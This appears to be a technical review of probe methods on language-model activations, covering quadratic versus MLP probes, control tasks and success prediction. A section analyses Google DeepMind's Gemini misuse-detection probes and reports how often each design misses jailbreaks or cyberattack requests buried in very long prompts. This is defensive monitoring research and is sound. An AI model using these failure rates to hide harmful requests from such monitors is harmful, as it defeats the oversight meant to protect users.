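x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

and the single terms are no longer zero. Whether a pair satisfies the rule can thus depend on the zero point of each neuron.

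There is still a good reason to include the single terms. Moving a neuron's zero point turns part of a product into single terms, so the shift changes which functions a probe without them can represent. Lee and Kondor add all lower-degree terms to their low-rank probes for this reason. But a probe only needs to have those terms available, and can use a product without giving them large weights. The polynomial classifier of Oldfield and colleagues meets this condition because it always contains a complete linear part.

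### Random labels as a control

A control task measures how much a probe can learn without help from the property under study. Hewitt and Liang call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity. They tested a bilinear probe on dependency links in ELMo, though their comparison of random part-of-speech tags didn't include products. The bilinear probe scores each possible link by multiplying the neurons of one word with the neurons of another. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary to always link to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

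| Probe | Real links | Random rules | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear with weight penalty | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Bilinear with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The bilinear probe could memorise most of the random rules, so its 89 percent accuracy on real links is weaker evidence about ELMo than it seems. The MLP scored 3.3 points higher on real links and 10.6 points higher on random ones. Dropout, which sets random inputs to zero during training, helped the bilinear probe considerably but did not make the MLPs reliably selective. Smaller hidden layers and weight penalties worked better for the MLPs, but only at particular settings.

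Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. In part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 percent compared with 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps the probe memorise.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used a control of this kind on six recent language models. One task was to name the first letter of a word. Nadaf first applied each model's output layer to the activations at intermediate layers, a method called the logit lens. On the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the right letter was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in at most 8.1 percent of cases at any layer. An MLP probe at layer 38 had a top-10 accuracy of 91.2 percent, and the same MLP trained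 on shuffled labels reached 34.6 percent.

The test words did not occur in the training data, so memorising words could not help either probe. The control measures how well a probe can do by learning which answers are common. Ten guesses from 26 letters would include the right one 38 percent of the time, so 0.346 is about what guessing would give. The test set was small, but the gap is too large to be chance. The published figures correspond to 124 and 47 correct answers out of 136, which would be 17 words, each in eight templates.

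The control mattered most when the task was naming an object's colour. The real probes had top-10 accuracies between 0.82 and 0.88, which would look like success without the control. The control probes scored between 0.88 and 0.99 and beat the real probe on all six models. There were only about eight colours, so a list of ten guesses can include all of them. Across the experiment, 591 probes fitted their training data almost perfectly, and 426 of these had an accuracy below 0.10 on new words.

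Nadaf's result doesn't show that the first letter needs a nonlinear probe, because the comparison includes no linear probe trained on the same labels. The logit lens uses only the directions that the model uses for its output, and a trained linear probe could use others. The result does support the point about counting coefficients, because the MLP generalised from only about 69 words even though its first layer alone has 3.67 million weights.

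Researchers can also design the control around a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on hidden states from a chain of reasoning to predict whether inserting each state elsewhere will lead the model to recover the right answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels had a higher AUROC than these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

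### Description length and complexity

A probe's final accuracy doesn't show how many examples it needed. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov (2020) proposed measuring this by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activation vectors. The labels take fewer bits when the probe predicts them better.

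In one version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks and trains the probe on all earlier blocks before encoding the next. Suppose there are 300 yes-or-no labels in three equal blocks. The first block takes 100 bits, because there is no trained probe yet. A linear probe might then need 0.6 bits per label in the second block and 0.5 in the third, for a total of 210 bits. A quadratic probe might need 0.9 and then 0.4, for a total of 230 bits. The quadratic probe predicts better in the third block but has the longer description, because it took more data to learn. A developer with plenty of labelled prompts might still choose it.

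Another approach is to report accuracy and complexity separately instead of combining them. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel et al., 2020) plots the accuracy of many probes against their complexity, which can be measured by how well a probe fits shuffled labels. A probe is worth considering only if no simpler probe is at least as accurate. The full quadratic head fails this test on subject–verb agreement, where the rank-one head was smaller, more accurate, and had a much smaller gap between training and test pairs. The full quadratic probe also fails on grammatical number, where the linear probe did slightly better.

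### Whether a probe can be too powerful

Pimentel and colleagues had argued earlier in 2020 that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find. The mutual information between a representation and a label is the amount by which knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the label. A probe gives a lower bound for it:

information ≥ uncertainty about the label − the probe's average loss

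A more accurate probe has a lower loss and gives a tighter bound. If the aim is to estimate the information, restricting the probe can only make the estimate worse.

With an ideal probe and unlimited data, a layer that preserved the text perfectly would score as high as any other, even if the model had computed nothing useful. Alain and Bengio illustrate this problem by comparing a photograph with a hexadecimal dump. Pimentel and colleagues also recognised it, and their plots of accuracy against probe complexity are one response.

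Lee and Kondor take the opposite view and consider only families of probes with a fixed number of coefficients, to limit how much of a probe's success can come from its own power. But a fixed number can still be large, and their full quadratic probe would also have enough coefficients to fit any labels on most datasets.

Control tasks don't settle the dispute, because it isn't obvious what they measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48 percent on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points less than on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's standard it would have been the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain information about random labels. Each random tag depends on the identity of its word,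 which language models represent, so some of the accuracy on the control task may come from the representation.

Nadaf's argument that a stronger decoder can never recover less information holds for the best function in a larger family, but not for the function that training finds. In the bias audits, the kernel probe lost information that a linear probe recovered. The same happened in Nadaf's own experiments. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B had to give the past tense of a verb, the logit lens had a top-10 accuracy of 0.678, and the MLP probe reached only 0.056. The likely reason is that nearly every verb has a different answer, so the MLP never learned to output the past tense of verbs it hadn't seen in training. The logit lens uses an output layer that already covers the whole vocabulary.

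Whether a probe is too powerful depends on its purpose. Estimating the total information requires a powerful probe and enough data to train it. Showing that the model has already computed a property requires a restricted probe, because a powerful one might compute the property itself. For a monitor, power is harmful only if it makes the probe fail on the inputs it will receive, which a developer can test directly.

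### Test data from another source

Random labels can show that a probe memorises, but not that it has learned a quirk of the dataset. If harmful prompts in a collection tend to be longer, shuffling the labels also removes the connection between the labels and length. A probe that relies on length will then do well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones, so its selectivity will be high. High selectivity is therefore only evidence that the representation encodes something that predicts the labels in that dataset, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, treats it as evidence that the representation encodes the target property.

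A test set from another source can expose such a quirk, as the ten-point drop on WildGuardMix's separately built test set suggests. Hai and Li created a quirk on purpose by resampling the training sentences so that gender was correlated with whether a sentence described a profession or a trait. They then tested the probe on balanced sentences. The linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.699 with no correlation to 0.615 with a correlation of 0.8. They drew only one sample for each correlation strength, and the AUROC at 0.2 was higher than with no correlation, so the experiment supports an overall loss but not a precise relationship between correlation strength and AUROC.

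Test data from a new source must also lack the correlations that could inflate a probe's score. Hai and Li trained gender probes only on sentences with gender markers, then applied them to neutral sentences about 16 professions. The probes' scores distinguished professions with mostly male workers from those with mostly female workers, with AUROCs between 0.688 and 0.873. In a new dataset where most nurses are women and most engineers are men, this sensitivity to profession would make a probe look better at detecting gender than it is. A dataset that mentions equal numbers of men and women in each profession would show how much of the probe's score depends on the stereotype.

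## Reasoning models and deployed monitors

Several papers from 2026 compare linear probes on recent language models with more flexible probes, usually MLPs or something more elaborate. Some report large gains, but without a quadratic probe in the comparison, the results don't show whether products of two activations explain those gains.

### Predicting success before the model answers

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether it would solve a maths or coding problem. A developer could use such a probe to send each question to the cheapest model likely to solve it. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, using linear probes to choose among five models matched the best model's 92 percent accuracy at about 70 percent lower cost.

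The probes read the activation vector at one of the last tokens of the prompt, after the question and before the answer. The linear probes used logistic regression, and the MLP probes had one hidden layer of 256 units. The label was whether the model's answer was correct, either in a single attempt that always took the most likely next token or by majority vote over five sampled attempts. These are the AUROCs, averaged over three maths datasets:

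| Model | Answer | Problems solved | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Single | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Vote | 76.3% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Single | 80.9% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Vote | 82.7% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Single | 52.5% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Vote | 58.3% | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | Vote | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
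| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | Vote | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | Vote | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The linear and MLP probes nearly tied on the specialised maths models. The MLP's largest gain was on gpt-oss at high effort, where the model reasons longest before answering. On coding problems, the MLP scored lower than the linear probe in all six comparisons, including 0.64 against 0.69 for gpt-oss at high effort.

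The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B suggest caution about differences of this size. The MLP was 0.07 ahead on single answers and 0.08 behind on majority votes. Both sets of labels come from the same model and the same problems, so it is hard to see why the representation would be nonlinear for one and linear for the other, and the differences are probably partly due to chance.

### Why the MLP probe gained at high effort

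Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning changes the representation so that a linear probe can no longer separate successes from failures, even though the information is still there. However, the probes read the activations before the model starts reasoning, so the reasoning can't affect them. The effort setting can, because it is part of the prompt. Reasoning does change the labels, because a model that thinks longer solves different problems.

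A change in the labels alone could lower the linear probe's score. Lugoloobi and colleagues also probed for how hard people find a problem, using about 3,800 school competition questions with difficulty ratings based on students' results. On gpt-oss, linear probes predicted these ratings well at every effort level, with rank correlations of 0.83 or 0.84. At low effort, gpt-oss tends to fail on problems that people find hard, so a probe can rely on human difficulty, which is a strongly linear feature. At high effort, gpt-oss solves many of those problems, and the correlation between the probe's predictions and human difficulty falls from about 0.65 to 0.45.

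The remaining failures may have several unrelated causes, such as an ambiguous question or a calculation that is too long. If each cause has its own direction, a nonlinear probe can do better than a linear one even if no two features interact. The same is true of categories of harm.

The gain may also be partly due to chance. One of the three datasets in the average is AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. At high effort, gpt-oss solved 28 of them (93.3 percent) and failed two. The AUROC therefore depends on 56 pairs of a failure and a success, and each failed problem appears in half of them. Suppose two probes differ only in how they rank one failed problem, with one probe placing it below every success and the other placing it above them all. Their AUROCs would differ by 0.5 on AIME and by 0.17 in the three-dataset average. A single problem could therefore account for the whole gain of 0.12.

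The MLP did worse at predicting the share of sampled answers that were correct. On the school competition problems, the linear probe's rank correlation with the true share fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort, while the MLP's fell from 0.44 to 0.11. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the MLP's recovery depends on the task, and that the signal may become less accessible, not just nonlinear.

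But these probes had only 640 training problems. With 2,880 neurons as input, the MLP has about 738,000 weights, so it may have overfitted, like the nonlinear probes in the bias audits. The small training set can't be the only reason, because the same 640 problems were enough for an MLP to predict human difficulty with a correlation of 0.80 at high effort. The success labels were noisier, because each was the share of correct answers out of only five. These shares could take only six values, and at high effort most were probably 1.

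### Pooling and nonlinearity in the Gemini probes

Misuse is harder to detect in a deployed chatbot than in short test prompts, because a harmful request can be buried in a very long text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published by Google DeepMind in January 2026, compares probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind says the findings informed probes it has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

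The long test prompts contain over 900,000 tokens on average. A 500-token attack in such a prompt contributes less than a thousandth of the average activation vector, so how a probe combines tokens, called pooling, matters a great deal. The main probes are:

- A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens.
- The same kind of linear probe with a different pooling step in use. It computes a moving average of the token scores and takes the highest value.
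- An attention probe, which passes each token's activations through a small MLP and then takes a weighted average of the token scores. It learns which tokens to weight most.
- A MultiMax probe, which also begins with an MLP but takes the highest-scoring token for each of several learned scores and adds up the results.
- A rolling attention probe, which computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest.

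The test error in the last column combines misses and false alarms on nine kinds of prompt. All probes were trained only on short prompts, except the one marked otherwise.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 3.0% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
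| Attention | 87.9% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 5.2% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Found by automated search | 4.8% | 11.3% | 1.7% | 2.53% |

The two linear rows show the effect of pooling without nonlinearity in the token scores. Changing the pooling reduced the share of missed jailbreaks (attacks reworded to get past safeguards) from 70.5 to 3.0 percent, while false alarms on short ordinary prompts stayed at about 1 percent. So a linear score on individual tokens already contained most of the information needed to catch jailbreaks, and averaging had diluted it. However, the second linear probe flagged 75 percent of harmless cybersecurity conversations, compared with 8 percent for the first.

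The two attention rows use the same kind of probe and show the effect of training data. Adding long prompts to the training set reduced the share of long attacks missed from 87.9 to 1.3 percent and the test error from 3.53 to 2.38 percent, but made training 22 times as expensive. Rolling attention achieved almost the same result by changing only the pooling.

No two probes in the main table differ only in nonlinearity. The attention probe's error is 2.65 points lower than the averaging linear probe's, but the attention probe both adds an MLP and pools differently. An MLP probe that averages over tokens would separate the two changes, but the table doesn't include one. The published errors fit a weighting in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts 25 times as much as a missed attack, although the paper states a factor of 10. With the factor of 25, jailbreaks account for about 45 percent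 of the attention probe's advantage, and the linear probe with different pooling catches nearly as many jailbreaks as the attention probe.

The linear probes may also have been poorly trained. In a separate test on public datasets with Gemma 2 9B, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports a median AUROC of 0.814 for linear probes trained with the same system as its other probes. Logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944 on the same datasets. On a virtue ethics dataset, the linear probe scored 0.67 and logistic regression scored 0.99. The researchers attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. Attention probes reached 0.975, a gain of 0.161 over the poorly trained linear probes but only 0.031 over logistic regression. If the cyberattack experiment had the same problem, part of the 2.65-point difference comes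 from poor training of the linear probes.

### Multiplication in the attention and search-designed probes

Attention pooling itself contains products. Let a_j be the number that determines how much weight token j receives, and b_j the token's score. If the a_j vary only slightly, the weighted average is approximately

b̄ + cov(a, b)

where b̄ is the plain average of the scores and the second term is the covariance of a and b across tokens. The covariance is an average of products, so an attention probe can respond to two properties that occur together in the same token. Even without an MLP, it would not be a linear probe with a neutral way of combining tokens.

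The probe found by automated search multiplies more directly. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, starting from an attention probe. The final design passes each token through an MLP, computes two weighted sums p and g of the result, and multiplies them as

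p · softplus(g)

Softplus is a smooth curve that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. Near g = 0 it is about 0.69 + 0.5g, so p × softplus(g) is roughly 0.69p + 0.5pg, a linear term plus an interaction term. But p and g are sums of MLP outputs, so pg is not a product of two neurons or of two linear scores.

It is unclear whether this multiplication helps. An earlier design from the same search, without it, had a test error of 2.87 percent, compared with 2.53 percent for the final one. But the final design also uses the lowest token score in addition to the highest and adds two training penalties, so any of these changes could explain the difference. The researchers report no test of the final design with only the softplus gate removed. The rolling attention probe, which has no such gate, does about as well as the final design. When the researchers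 resampled their results for 100 random starting points per design, rolling attention beat the search-designed probe 51 percent of the time.

### Concepts that are hard for both kinds of probe

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) mainly compares 19 ways of pooling activations, but it also compares linear and MLP probes with the pooling held fixed. The benchmark covers 17 concepts in three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly using passages of 300 to 500 tokens. Before comparing pooling methods, Agarwal used averaged activations to check whether each concept suited a linear probe, and flagged a concept as nonlinear if an MLP's AUROC was at least 0.03 higher.

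The hardest concepts for linear probes were causation, hedging, contrast, legal formality and negation density. Agarwal reports that the MLP did even worse on all five, by 0.008 to 0.18, and concludes that the models do not represent these concepts in a usable form at the chosen layer. However, the published lists conflict, because legal formality and negation density also appear among the concepts on which the MLP was at least 0.03 better.

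Four of the five concepts have average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.41, which is far below chance, though Agarwal describes it as near chance. With about 700 positive and 700 negative passages, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of only about 0.015. A probe that scores 0.40 has therefore learned something that tends to rank negative passages above positive ones.

The way Agarwal built the data could cause this. For these five concepts, each negative passage is a positive one with the relevant words removed or replaced. In five-fold cross-validation, the probe trains on four fifths of the passages and predicts the rest. If the folds don't keep each original and its edited version together, most test passages have a near-copy in the training data with the opposite label. A probe that memorises its training passages will then give many test passages the wrong label, and an MLP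 that memorises better will mislabel more of them. If this happened, the scores are weak evidence that the models lack these concepts.

The MLP's gains were on concepts of medium difficulty, where linear probes already had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.90. The check flagged toxicity, frustration and deference in all three models, and the sentiment of film reviews in two. A passage can be toxic in many ways, so the gain on toxicity may not come from an interaction. Across the concepts in the 0.70 to 0.90 range, the best pooling method scored 0.042 to 0.113 higher than using only the last token.

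### Products inside feed-forward blocks

We would have more reason to expect quadratic probes to help if language models computed mostly with pairwise products. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) tested whether they do in three small models, GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m. The test covered all 12 of each model's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately between the attention steps.

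Whipp recorded the activations entering and leaving each block and calculated the linear map that best predicts the output from the input. Its R² on held-out tokens ranged from 0.22 to 0.996. Adjacent blocks sometimes differed widely, and two models with the same width and activation function had very different patterns. Whipp then froze the linear map and trained a rank-16 term made of products to predict the remaining error.

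The products added less than 0.01 to R² in the median block. The largest gains were 0.126 in one Pythia block and 0.078 in one llama block. Gains were unrelated to how nonlinear a block was, with a correlation of 0.004 across the 36 blocks. In GPT-2's most nonlinear blocks, where the linear map missed over 70 percent of the variance, the products added at most 0.008 to R².

Most of llama's blocks gained little, even though they multiply by design. Each block computes 3,072 pairs of weighted sums, passes one sum in each pair through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. Sixteen products can approximate this only if a few combinations dominate. The small gains therefore rule out a simple product structure in most blocks, but those blocks may still use a large number of different products.

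Whipp also replaced the linear map with a small network containing a hidden layer. Adding products to this network changed its R² by at most about 0.003 in the four blocks tested. In llama's early block, though, adding products to the linear map worked almost as well as using the network. R² rose from 0.402 with the linear map alone to 0.475 with products and 0.483 with the network, which had nearly twice as many parameters as the linear map with products.

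Calculating the linear map exactly matters in comparisons of this kind. When Whipp instead trained the linear map of an early GPT-2 block by gradient descent, its R² was only about 0.25 after 3,000 steps, although the best possible linear map reaches 0.95. The version with products came close to 0.95 in the same number of steps because its form made training easier. A researcher who compared only these two trained maps would have attributed a gain of 0.70 to the products, when their real contribution was about 0.002. The weak linear probes in the Gemini experiments suggest that the same error can occur in classification.

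### From layer maps to labels

The feed-forward test is only indirect evidence about probes, because its rank-16 term has to predict 768 outputs from the same 16 products, while a probe only has to produce one score. One product could be enough to detect a property even if it explained almost none of a block's output.

R² also gives most weight to the outputs that vary most, but a label can depend on a direction that varies little. Whipp found a similar mismatch when putting the fitted maps back into the models and measuring perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Replacing llama's first block with the linear map raised perplexity by 76. Adding products to the map reduced that increase to 43 but raised R² by only 0.002, so a small share of the variance was evidently important to the rest of the model.

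A nonlinear block can make a linear probe's task easier, for example by writing the exclusive or of two features along a separate direction. When a label depends on the product of two features that the model stores separately, as with subject–verb agreement, a quadratic probe can help even if no block multiplies them. The near-zero gains in most blocks therefore don't predict how often quadratic probes will improve classification.

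### The missing quadratic probe

Training a low-rank quadratic probe on the same activations and labels would be the most direct way to explain the MLP's gain on gpt-oss, but Lugoloobi and colleagues did not include one. A researcher could keep their linear probe fixed and add the term Σ_r λ_r (u_r·z)², starting with one direction and increasing the rank. At rank two this adds 5,762 weights, compared with about 738,000 in the MLP. At rank 256 the quadratic term would be about the same size as the MLP. Size matters here because MLPs as large as the polynomial probe achieved much of its gain on harmful prompts.

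If the rank-two probe reached 0.76, a single product or a pair of squares would be enough to explain the MLP's gain. The signs of the λs would help to tell which, since a product has λs of opposite sign. Two λs with the same sign would mean that success depends on distance from some centre, as it did for mentions of a country in BlueDot's network. If the score rose only gradually up to rank 64 or beyond, the probe would be making many small corrections. If it stayed near 0.64 while the MLP still scored higher, either the useful nonlinearity is not quadratic or the quadratic probe failed to learn it.

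The MATH dataset is large enough for this test. At high effort, gpt-oss fails on about 400 of the 5,000 test problems, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.015. Reporting MATH separately would also show whether the MLP's gain of 0.12 remains without the two AIME failures. But the 6,000 training problems would include only about 480 failures, so the quadratic term would need its own weight penalty, chosen on validation data.

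A comparison of the Gemini probes has to keep the pooling fixed. A researcher could use rolling attention throughout and compare linear, low-rank quadratic and MLP token scores. The quadratic probe should compute its products at each token before pooling, so that it can't multiply activations from unrelated parts of the text. The researcher would need to train each version to convergence and tune its settings separately. For the search-designed probe, replacing softplus(g) with a constant and retraining would test whether the multiplication helps.
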